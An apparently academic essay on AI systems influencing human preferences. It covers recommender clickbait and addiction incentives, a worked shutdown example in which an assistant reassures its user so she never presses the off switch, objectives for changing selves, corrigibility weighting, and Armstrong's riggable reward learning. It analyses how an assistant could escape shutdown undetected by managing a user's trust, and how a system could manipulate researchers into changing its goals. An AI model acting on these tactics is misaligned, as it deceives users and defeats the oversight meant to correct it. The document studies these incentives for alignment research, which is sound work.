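Influence thus brings a one-time loss followed by regular gains. In Bob's case, the first step yields 110 less than doing nothing, and each later step yields 90 more. If his initial objection were −10,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still be worthwhile over 113 steps, which is less than four months at one step a day.

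Bob's example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning about losses and gains applies. The theorem does not cover preferences that change by themselves, as most people's do. It also requires the new preference to be easier to satisfy in the long run. If a system could change someone in many ways, it seems likely that at least one would make her easier to satisfy, but the theorem does not prove this.

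### Why short horizons are no cure

If long horizons make influence worthwhile, designers could try building a system that considers only the current step. Such a system would never give up reward now to change someone's preferences for the sake of later reward. However, some forms of influence bring an immediate reward.

In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline attracts more engagement than ordinary news, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and values them less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user with normal expectations gives clickbait a reward of 12 and news 10, while a disillusioned user gives news 4 and clickbait even less. A recommender that considers one step at a time will show clickbait to a user with normal expectations, because the immediate reward is higher, and will disillusion her without planning to.

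A recommender that looks two steps ahead shows the user news first, because news followed by clickbait is worth 22 and clickbait followed by news is worth 16. If the process ends after two steps, the recommender shows clickbait last, since there is no later reward to lose. If it instead makes a new two-step plan at every step, it never reaches a final step and always shows news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

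A longer horizon can help a recommender avoid clickbait by taking delayed losses of reward into account. But it can also allow influence that takes several steps, or that lowers reward at first and raises it later. A recommender with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait might therefore learn to make its users addicted. No rule about the length of the horizon can remove all influence incentives. Carroll and colleagues construct one process in which influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and another in which it is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

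A system's horizon can itself be unclear. A recommender may choose only the next video, but choose it by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. This prediction depends on the videos it will show her afterwards. If engineers repeatedly retrain the recommender on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that maximises viewing time over the whole session. It will then behave like a system with a long horizon, although it never explicitly plans beyond the next video.

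### A user who may stop trusting her assistant

The following example applies the model to shutdown. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature.

An assistant has two periods of work to do for a user. Each period is worth 10 to her if she trusts the assistant and −10 if she is wary of it. A period with the assistant off is worth 0 either way. Before the work begins, the assistant can defer by leaving her free to press the off switch, block the switch, or reassure her so that she does not press it. Reassuring her subtracts 1 from the total value. The objective is real-time reward, which values each period by her preference during that period.

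In Case A, the user's preference is fixed but unknown. She is equally likely to be trusting or wary, and nothing the assistant says can change which. If the assistant defers, a trusting user lets it work, which is worth 20, and a wary user switches it off, which is worth 0, so the average is 10. If it blocks the switch, it works in both cases, which is worth 20 with a trusting user and −20 with a wary one, so the average is 0. If it talks her out of pressing the switch, it also works in both cases, but reassuring her subtracts 1, so the average is −1.

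In **Case B**, her preference can change. She starts out trusting, but there is an even chance that she will turn wary before the work begins, and reassurance really does prevent this. Deferring is still worth 10 and blocking 0, for the same reasons as before. But if the assistant reassures her, she remains trusting and values the work at 20, so reassurance is worth 19.

| Assistant's policy | Case A: fixed preference | Case B: changing preference |
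|---|---|---|
| Defer | 10 | 10 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 0 |
| Reassure her | −1 | 19 |

Case A is a version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, and as in their theorem, the assistant does best by deferring to a rational human. In Case B, when the work begins, the assistant is just as uncertain about what the human will want and has just as much reason not to block the switch. But it can remove its uncertainty before she decides, by making sure that she will want it to continue. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent cannot change what it will observe.

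Case B contains an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. She turns wary half the time under the inaction baseline, but never under the best policy. The influence here consists of keeping her preference the same.

### When reassurance changes only the request

Real reassurance may stop a person from pressing the switch without changing how she values the work. Suppose it keeps the user in Case B trusting with probability $r$ and otherwise affects only her shutdown request. If it keeps her trusting, the work is worth 20. If it affects only the request, she is as likely to be wary as she would have been anyway, but she does not press the switch, so the work is worth 0 on average. Reassuring her is then worth

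$$20r + 0(1-r) - 1 = 20r - 1$$

Reassurance is better than deferring when $20r - 1 > 10$, or $r > 0.55$. At $r = 0$, it is worth −1, as in Case A, because it prevents the request without changing her preference.

The assistant can do better still if it tries to change her preference and leaves her free to press the switch. If the attempt fails, she remains as likely to turn wary as before, and she switches the assistant off if she does. The total is then

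$$20r + 10(1-r) - 1 = 9 + 10r$$

This is more than $20r - 1$ for every $r$ below 1, and it is better than deferring without reassurance when $r$ is more than 0.1. The assistant has a reason to keep the switch working, because if reassurance fails, she can still prevent work that she would not want. It also has a reason to influence what she wants so that she is less likely to switch it off.

The longer an assistant works with someone, the more attractive this policy becomes. With $N$ periods of work instead of two, reassurance that leaves the switch alone is worthwhile when $r$ is more than $1/(5N)$. For 20 periods, a 1% chance of keeping her trusting is enough to break even. If reassurance also suppresses her request, $r$ has to be more than $0.5 + 1/(10N)$, so suppression remains a poor policy for a job of any length unless it usually changes her preferences too.

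An assistant that counted only the current step would not accept a loss of 1 to reassure her, since the benefit comes later. But if she found reassurance pleasant, so that it brought an immediate gain of 1 instead, this assistant would reassure her too.

The influence in Case B would be hard to detect. The switch works, and the assistant never ignores a request. A comparison of her preferences at the beginning and the end would show that she was trusting both times. Carey and Everitt's obedience and vigilance conditions would not rule out the influence either. The assistant would stop if she asked, and she would ask if shutdown were better by her own values, but because of the reassurance it never is. Thorstad requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, but whether this rules out the influence depends on what counts as trying. The assistant may be aiming only for a satisfied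 user, who then has no reason to make a request.

### What the result depends on

The gain from reassuring her depends on a comparison between two versions of the same person. Real-time reward adds the trusting user's rewards to the wary user's as if they were on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example in which both preferences favour inaction:

| Current preference | Do nothing | Influence |
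|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

Her next preference is the influenced one if the system takes the influence action and the original one if it does nothing. Under both preferences, doing nothing is better by 5 at every step. But starting from the original preference, two steps of inaction are worth 10 by real-time reward, while influence followed by inaction is worth 0 + 25 = 25. The system therefore changes her against the wishes of both versions of her, because the influenced version assigns higher numbers. Subtracting 20 from each of those numbers would remove the incentive without changing how the influenced version ranks policies.

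*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post about an AI system told to satisfy human preferences, points out that shifting or rescaling a possible utility function can be harmless if the system cannot influence which utility function a person has, but can make a large difference if it can. The same is true in the shutdown example. Suppose we add 10 per period to everything the wary user might experience, so that work is worth 0 to her and having the assistant off is worth 10. This does not change her choices. In Case A, all three policies gain 10 and keep their order. In Case B, deferring is now worth 20 and reassurance is still worth 19, so the assistant does better by deferring. The original result therefore assumes that being without the assistant is worth no more to a wary user than to a trusting one. Her choices at the switch cannot confirm this assumption, because they show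 only how each version of her ranks the options.

The post considers using this sensitivity as a warning sign. If small changes in how designers define the objective lead the system to give people very different values, the system is probably manipulating them. But the post notes that this test would miss a system that turns a person into a "yes-man" who agrees with whatever it suggests, because the system could have a reason to do so under many different definitions of the objective. A user who trusts her assistant whatever it does is close to being a yes-man.

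The penalty for reassurance is also small in this example. In Case B, the assistant would leave her alone if the penalty were more than 10. The penalty can include her objection to being managed, but only as a feeling about the act of reassurance at the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express a preference about which preferences to have. A person may be content with her assistant and still not want the assistant to be the reason she is content. If this can be represented only as a fixed penalty, the return from a long enough job will outweigh it, as it outweighed Bob's −100.

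The assistant also needs an estimate of how reassurance will affect her, but it does not need to be certain. Its expected reward depends only on its average estimate of $r$. If it thinks $r$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the average is 0.6, and reassurance that suppresses her request is worth 11, slightly more than deferring. Uncertainty about its influence will deter it from reassuring her only if the average is low enough to make deferring the better option.

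A further assumption is that the objective distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in requests. Suppose a user wants to switch off the assistant because she correctly suspects that it reads her private email. If the assistant persuades her that it does not, she may stop wanting to switch it off, but what she cares about has not changed. Kanwal and Tran represent a person's beliefs and preferences as separate variables, so their framework can describe the difference. Carroll and colleagues' model includes both in θ, so it counts a user as satisfied even if she is satisfied only because she was deceived.

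Separating them is harder in practice, because a system can observe neither beliefs nor preferences directly. It has to infer both from her behaviour and words, which reassurance also affects. If designers train the assistant on how satisfied she says she is, every reassurance that makes her sound satisfied will count as a success. For the assistant, $r$ is then the probability that she sounds satisfied, which may be well above 0.55 even if reassurance hardly ever changes what she values.

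The result depends on using real-time reward, but replacing it would not necessarily make the switch safer. In Case B, the user starts out trusting. If the objective used that original preference for both periods, her later wariness would not count, and the assistant's best option would change from reassuring her to blocking the switch, which would be worth 20.

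## Which of a person's changing wishes should count

An assistant's best way of avoiding shutdown depends on which of a user's preferences it serves, so designers have to choose among them. People face the same choice about their own preferences. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, compares taking an umbrella on a walk with becoming a parent. Whether to take the umbrella depends partly on how much a person values staying dry. Having a child may change what she values, so she also has to decide whether to choose by the values she has now or by those she will have later.

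### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, each written as an objective for an AI system.

| Objective | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total reward, scoring each step by the preference she has at that step |
| Final reward | Total reward, scoring every step by the preference she has at the end |
| Initial reward | Total reward, scoring every step by the preference she had at the start |
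| Natural shifts reward | Total reward, scoring each step by an average of the preferences she might have had under inaction, weighted by their probabilities |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, choosing only among policies that leave the course of her preferences as it would be under inaction |
| Myopic reward | Reward at the current step only, scored by her current preference |
| Privileged reward | Total reward, scoring every step by one preference that the designers consider correct |
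| ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by every preference she could come to have, and no other such policy may do better by one preference without doing worse by another |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's wishes at that moment but, as in Bob's case, can favour changing those wishes. Myopic reward removes the incentive to plan such a change, but it makes the system less capable and leaves an incentive for influence that raises reward immediately, such as clickbait.

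Final reward relies on hindsight because people often understand what they wanted only afterwards. But the system can change the person whose hindsight it relies on. Showing Bob the conspiracy theories is the best policy even over a single step, because the influenced Bob then scores that step at 100, whereas the natural Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in how chatbots are usually trained, with people comparing answers after reading them. A chatbot can gain by flattering a reader or hiding information from her, as long as she prefers its answer when she rates it.

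The argument for optimising initial reward is that a system may seem to have no reason to change a person's later preferences if they never count. The most obvious flaw is that this can lock the person into their initial preferences. Suppose Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and designers train a therapy chatbot to maximise his present reward function over many conversations. The chatbot will encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

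Initial reward can also favour changing the preference it is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he would then score every further step at −10. Under real-time reward, which favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would leave Derek alone.

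Natural shifts reward allows for the changes a person would have gone through anyway, so it doesn't tie her to her original wishes. However, it doesn't aim to help her do better than she would have on her own, and it can still favour influencing her. Derek would keep his ambition if left alone, so a system with this objective would also push him into poetry.

Under constrained real-time reward, the AI by definition may not influence what a person wants, and it serves the wishes she has at each moment. This makes it very cautious, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. A tutor or therapy chatbot that could not change what anyone wanted would often be of little use.

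Privileged reward works well if designers pick the right preference, such as what a person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But nobody has a reliable way to find out what that is, or can put the person in that state and ask. A privileged preference can also have the same flaw as an initial one. For example, Derek ends up an unhappy poet if designers privilege his ambition.

ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits influence if the person would prefer it to inaction under all their possible preferences. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but would still agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. Bob's two preferences conflict over whether the system should act, so it must do nothing.

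### The same assistant under each objective

In Case B, a trusting user values each of two periods of work at 10. Unless the assistant reassures her, at a penalty of 1, she has an even chance of turning wary, which would make each period worth −10. The assistant can now also stay off, which is worth 0 and serves as the inaction baseline.

| Objective | Defer | Block the switch | Reassure her | Stay off | Best policy |
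|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 10 | 0 | 19 | 0 | Reassure |
| Final | 10 | 0 | 19 | 0 | Reassure |
| Initial | 10 | 20 | 19 | 0 | Block |
| Natural shifts | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Tie between all but reassuring |
| Constrained real-time | 10 | 0 | Ruled out | 0 | Defer |
| Myopic | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Defer |
| Privileged, trusting | 10 | 20 | 19 | 0 | Block |
| Privileged, wary | −10 | −20 | −21 | 0 | Stay off |
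| ParetoUD (trusting / wary) | 10 / −10 | 20 / −20 | 19 / −21 | 0 / 0 | Stay off |

The myopic entries count only the step at which the assistant makes each choice, on the assumption that it chooses between deferring and blocking when the work begins. For ParetoUD, the two numbers are the totals under her trusting preference and her wary preference.

Under initial reward, blocking the switch scores only 1 more than reassuring her. If blocking carried a penalty of 2, the assistant would instead reassure her, to keep her from interfering with what she originally wanted. Initial reward can therefore favour either way of resisting shutdown. But it does not always favour running, since the assistant would have stayed off if she had been wary at the start.

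The tie under natural shifts reward arises because the formula averages over what she might have wanted and ignores what she does want. A period of work therefore scores 0 whether she is trusting or wary, so the assistant learns nothing about the score from her decision at the switch and gains nothing by deferring to her. If the formula instead used the preference she would have had in each case, deferring would be worth 10 and blocking 0.

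ParetoUD rules out even deference. Half the time, the person stays trusting and lets the assistant work. By the wary preference she could have developed but didn't, that work is worth −20, so deference averages −10, which is worse than inaction. An assistant that must satisfy every preference she might have developed therefore cannot start work at all.

Only constrained real-time reward and myopic reward favour deferring. Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant may not reassure her, and a myopic assistant ignores the later benefit of reassuring her. Neither reason depends on settling which of her preferences should count.

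### An instruction to ignore later requests

Some people say in advance which of their wishes should count. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose she had also told it to refuse if she later tried to switch it off, because she expected to be tempted.

Economists studied such arrangements long before AI assistants existed. Carroll and colleagues survey work by Robert Strotz on people who commit themselves in advance because they know they will not keep to a plan, and by Thomas Schelling on people who get others to enforce their rules for them. In these cases, which include attempts to give up smoking, it is usually clear which wish is better for the person. An AI system could be a better enforcer than a friend because it can commit to carrying out a plan, but Carroll and colleagues add the condition "assuming the person cannot switch it off", so an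 off switch removes this advantage.

There is a good case for following Alice's earlier instruction. She foresaw the conflict and decided how to resolve it while she was not hungry. If her latest wish always wins, nobody can help her keep a resolution. And if the assistant weakened her resolve, following her later wish lets it benefit from its own influence.

On the other hand, Alice has to live with the consequences in June, and by then she may know things she could not have known in January, such as what it is like to have an assistant refuse her dinner for months. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and who she is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on this argument to warn that anchoring people to their current values may prevent such experiences.

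A later wish may also be one that the person was already working towards. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, starts from a paradox. If someone's new values continue her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued. If they break with her old ones, the change happens to her and is not something she does. Callard answers that a person's earlier values can depend on the ones she is trying to acquire. Someone who uses an assistant while trying to become more independent may one day want to switch it off for good. Because she was aiming at that wish, it has some claim to authority over her earlier ones, a claim that a wish the assistant gave her would not have.

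These arguments do not settle what the assistant should do about Alice's dinner, but shutdown is different. Alice can order a burger herself if the assistant refuses, but if it refuses to shut down, she loses her means of correcting it. She may need to correct it in cases her earlier instruction did not foresee, such as when it has misunderstood her diet or developed a fault. Her earlier instruction can therefore govern what the assistant does while it is on, while her current wishes decide whether it is shut down.

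Treating her instruction to ignore later shutdown requests as binding would also give the assistant a new reason to influence her. Suppose its objective then scores all the work by the preference she had when she gave the instruction. If the assistant obtains the instruction while she trusts it, it can block the off switch and score 20, compared with 10 for deferring. It would therefore have an incentive to ask for the instruction when she is especially pleased with it.

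Letting Alice control the off switch does weaken her commitment, because she can always turn off the assistant and then order whatever she likes. If she needs a firmer commitment, she could give a friend control of the switch, so that a person at least still decides whether to shut the assistant down.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging over a person's earlier and later selves rather than choosing between them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he asks a person facing a decision to consider how good each possible outcome would be by the values of each of her selves in that outcome, and to take a weighted average of those ratings. She should then choose the act with the highest expected average.

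In the shutdown example, let $w$ be the weight on the preference the user starts with and $1-w$ the weight on the preference she has when the work begins. Deferring is worth 10 and reassurance 19 whatever the weights, because the assistant then works only for a user who still trusts it. If it blocks the switch and she turns wary, the weighted value is $20w - 20(1-w)$. If she stays trusting, it is 20. The average for blocking is therefore

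$$\tfrac12 \times 20 + \tfrac12\,\big(20w - 20(1-w)\big) = 20w$$

Reassurance is best up to $w = 0.95$ and blocking is best above that, so deferring is never best. Even if reassurance were unavailable, deferring would beat blocking only if $w$ were below one half, meaning that the person's wishes when she faces the switch count for more than her wishes at the start.

Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's theory as a significant advance but raise two difficulties. If a person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead her to inconsistent plans. Her weights are also hard to separate from her utility function. For example, Bob's aversion to conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist should count.

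In the draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this kind of weighting to an AI system's own goals, so that it will let people change them. Suppose a system has made 500 paperclips and its utility function gives each one a value of 1. If it keeps this goal, it will make 500 more, for a total value of 1,000. If it lets people change its goal to staples, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 under its new utility function. The change is therefore worth 500 under the present goal and 5,000 under the new one. An ordinary utility maximiser uses only its present goal, so it refuses the change because 500 is less than 1,000. A system that weights both goals equally values the change at 2,750 and accepts it.

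The system accepts only because each staple is worth so much under the new goal. A staple has to be worth more than 3. If it were worth 1, the average would be 500 and the system would refuse. Goldstein calls this "sweetening", and adds that the system must also trust people to give it the goal they promised. To make it accept shutdown in the same way, people would need to offer it a goal under which being off was worth more than 1,500.

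Goldstein acknowledges that this gives the system a reason to manipulate people. Instead of making paperclips, it could try to make its utility function more generous, and if only its researchers can do that, it gains by manipulating them into doing so. Pettigrew had noticed a similar problem in human choices. With equal weights, a person may have to choose whichever career would best shape her values to fit it.

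One remedy, which Goldstein takes from Pettigrew, is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. In the staples example, a weight of 8/9 on the present goal makes the change worth 1,000, the same as refusing. If each staple were worth 100, the weight would have to be 98/99. With these weights, the system has no reason to seek the change or to accept it, so even a slight penalty for cooperating would lead it to refuse.

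This remedy does not help the user who may turn wary. If she is reassured, her preference stays the same, so she keeps her full weight and reassurance is still worth 19. If she turns wary, she is less like her present self and gets less weight, which makes overriding her more attractive. Lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the value of blocking the switch from 10 to 18.

Goldstein's other remedy is for the system to give weight to possible future goals only when it evaluates actions that take little effort, perhaps measured by the amount of computation. It evaluates all other actions by its present goal. Accepting an offer from its researchers takes little effort, whereas a campaign of manipulation takes a lot. But some manipulation, such as saying a few soothing words to a user, also takes very little effort, and Goldstein concedes that a system might still use "low grade manipulation",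 a series of easy and innocent-looking acts that each make a change of goal slightly more likely.

Goldstein's example gives no weight to the system's past goals, which he thinks is sensible for a corrigible system. If future systems gave weight to their past goals, there would always be a limit to how far people could change them. Loyalty to earlier resolutions can be admirable in a person, but it makes an AI system harder to correct.

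### When a change of values is legitimate

Giving someone's later values less weight because they differ from her present ones ignores how she came to have them. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann treats how people's values change as the central question. Her series of posts *The Value Change Problem* argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. It concludes that designers should make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

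When the assistant reassures its user, it stops her preference from changing, so the concern is that it prevents a legitimate change. Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person herself determines it. If the user would have turned wary after thinking about how many evenings she spends with the assistant, reassuring her would stop her from reaching her own conclusion. But if she was about to turn wary because of a false rumour that the assistant sells her data, a truthful correction would help her decide for herself. This criterion is less helpful for Alice's instruction to ignore her later requests, because she herself decided one thing in January and another in June.

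The two wary users could have identical payoffs and probabilities, like Bob and Diana, the woman whose AI trainer nudges her off the couch. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single model that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and suppose that nudging Diana is right but influencing Bob is wrong. Any objective that depends only on states, actions, probabilities and rewards will then give the wrong answer in one of the cases.

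A full description of what Bob and Diana want might tell their cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers can elicit everything relevant from people, especially in the form of rewards. Designers could write a separate objective for each of these two simple cases, but not for every situation that a general assistant will meet.

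One could instead rely on the person's own judgement. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people think afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that manipulation could produce that judgement, and proposes that people should consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this requirement to every preference a person could come to have.

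Pettigrew's test would stop the system from influencing Bob, who objects beforehand, but it would not stop the assistant from reassuring its user. She is trusting both before and after, and by her trusting preferences reassurance is worth 19 and deferring 10. She would have objected if she had become wary, but she never does, so the test doesn't count that objection. ParetoUD does count it, but then it doesn't let the assistant work at all.

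### Wishes about one's own wishes

A person may also have preferences about her own preferences. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish she did not. The economist David George used such second-order preferences to judge whether a change in someone's tastes makes her better off. One worry is that second-order preferences can change too, and that judging those changes would require third-order preferences, and so on. George replied that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that the judgement is still possible as long as second-order preferences do not change in step with them.

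If Alice still wishes in June that she wanted healthy food, her second-order preference gives the assistant a reason to side with her January instruction. If she has also stopped wishing that, the assistant no longer has this reason to favor her earlier instruction over her current wishes. The assistant may even have caused both changes, since soothing her worries about her health could remove the wish to eat better along with the resolution.

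Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one preference to another. In the shutdown example, suppose the user objects to living with a preference that the assistant has managed, and each period of doing so is worth $-k$ to her. Over $N$ periods, reassuring her is worth $(10-k)N - 1$ and deferring is worth $5N$. If $k$ is 5 or more, deferring is better however long the job lasts. Unlike a one-time penalty for reassuring her, this penalty grows with the length of the job.

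This works only if she still objects after the assistant has reassured her. An assistant that can make her trust it may also be able to make her stop minding how it gained that trust. Designers would then have to make the objective keep counting an objection she no longer has, which again means choosing an earlier preference over a later one.

### Proposals to govern preference change

Some recent work tries to limit how AI systems affect preferences without first settling which preference is correct. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model whole populations in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, a user's values $V$ move towards those that best suit her circumstances, $E$, and towards her assistant's model of her values, $M$. The assistant meanwhile updates its model from her current values:

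$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

Let $w_L$ be the rate at which she learns from her circumstances and $\alpha$ the strength of the assistant's pull. Suppose her circumstances change by the same amount at every step. If we leave out the influence of other people and random exploration, these rules imply that she ends up $(1+\alpha/\lambda)/w_L$ steps behind them. With $w_L = 0.1$, she would be 10 steps behind without the assistant, and 30 steps behind with it if $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The assistant can hold her back by repeatedly drawing her towards a slightly outdated picture of herself, even if it never pushes her towards a new value.

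Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of a fixed strength can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances, and that adaptive alignment may be preferable. They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more the better it matches their values, so they may keep using it heavily even after neither the assistant nor their values suit their circumstances. Such users would have little reason to switch it off. However, the model assumes that circumstances determine which values would serve people best, and that assumption is in dispute for someone like Alice.

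Kanwal and Tran address the individual case. They criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice, and propose instead that a system should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
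- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: its effect on her preferences, compared with a baseline, must stay within a total budget and a limit for each step.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

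Empowerment gives the assistant a reason to leave the off switch alone, and epistemic integrity rules out reassuring the user with falsehoods. Neither clearly rules out reassuring her through a warm tone. Requiring her reflective endorsement doesn't rule it out either, because once she has been reassured, she is glad of it.

Bounded influence does apply. If a trusting preference counts as 1 and a wary one as −1, her average preference is 0 under inaction and 1 if the assistant always reassures her successfully. The difference is 1 in each period and 2 in total, so a budget below 2 would rule this out. But if the assistant could use a weaker reassurance that kept her trusting 20% of the time and otherwise had no effect, the total difference would be only 0.4. Reassuring her this way while leaving the switch in working order would be worth 11, still more than the 10 for deferring. An assistant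 with a budget of 0.4 would therefore use all of it, so the constraint limits how much the assistant influences her but doesn't remove its incentive to do so.

Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to specify. For a tutor, they suggest the right comparison might be with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction. To make these choices, designers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements, but at least they would have to do so openly.

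To apply the limit on influence, an assistant would have to estimate both what its user prefers and what she would have preferred without its influence. Much of its evidence would come from conversations in which it may already have influenced her.

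## Learning what people want without steering it

An assistant that learns from a person's answers can often affect what she says. If it will later act on the preferences it learns, and some are easier to satisfy than others, it gains by steering her answers toward the easier ones. Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An assistant can steer answers without lying, for example by asking when people are tired, asking leading questions, or choosing whom to ask. Several designs try to remove the gain from steering while still letting the assistant learn.

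### An agent that would rather not ask

In Armstrong's example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent does not know whether it should bake cakes or kill people and considers the two equally likely. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 if it isn't. The agent can also ask its programmers, whose answer would tell it which is right.

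A badly designed agent judges its later actions by the values it has now. If it asks what people want, it will end up either making one cake or causing three deaths. These are worth 0.5 and 1.5 under its present half-and-half values, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Designers can correct this by having the agent score each outcome by the values it will have in that outcome. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks.

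This correction fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmers would say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split between cake and death until it hears the answer. It would therefore avoid asking. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

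Armstrong proposes a condition called "conservation of expected ethics" to rule this out. Write $C(u)$ for the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. Then for every action $a$ and every fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

The agent can still learn, since its estimate can move from 50% to 0% or 100%. But none of its actions must shift the estimate in a direction the agent can predict. Correctly updated beliefs about ordinary facts work this way, because an agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent whose values meet this condition.

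### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), defines two ways a learning process can go wrong. A learning process here is a rule that uses the whole history of an agent's actions and observations to assign a probability to each possible reward function.

- The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that it expects to learn.
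- The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change, so that the history serves purely as evidence about those facts. Otherwise it is *influenceable*.

If $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be and $h$ for a history, an uninfluenceable process has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

In one example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Success is easier for a banker, who gets a reward of 10, than for a doctor, who gets 1.

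| What the parents would say | Ask the mother | Ask the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and either of them will report it. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents answer independently, neither is better to ask, but when their answers happen to differ, the choice of parent still determines the career.

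A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because asking her scores 9 and asking the father scores 1. Yet by the banker's reward function, asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9, and by the doctor's, 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way.

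Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, there is an even chance that its reward function will favour white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. Given that it is playing white, reversing the rule changes its reward function from one that favours white to one that favours black, which is why Armstrong's condition has to hold given any fact.

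A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds yields the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the equivalent process can include reward functions that nobody intended, even though the agent can't influence them. When the parents answer independently, for example, it treats a world in which both would say "banker" as one where the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. Designers therefore also have to make sure the agent learns about the right facts.

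### Asking what a person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in the next hour can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

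The two kinds of agent were compared in a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct. If both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent asks neither and goes to the money, because while it remains unsure it can count half of the banker's reward of 10. It expects 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the stethoscope and gets 0.9. If the parents answer independently, the ordinary agent asks the father, who is nearer. It expects 5.2 and gets 2.45, while the counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and gets 5.0.

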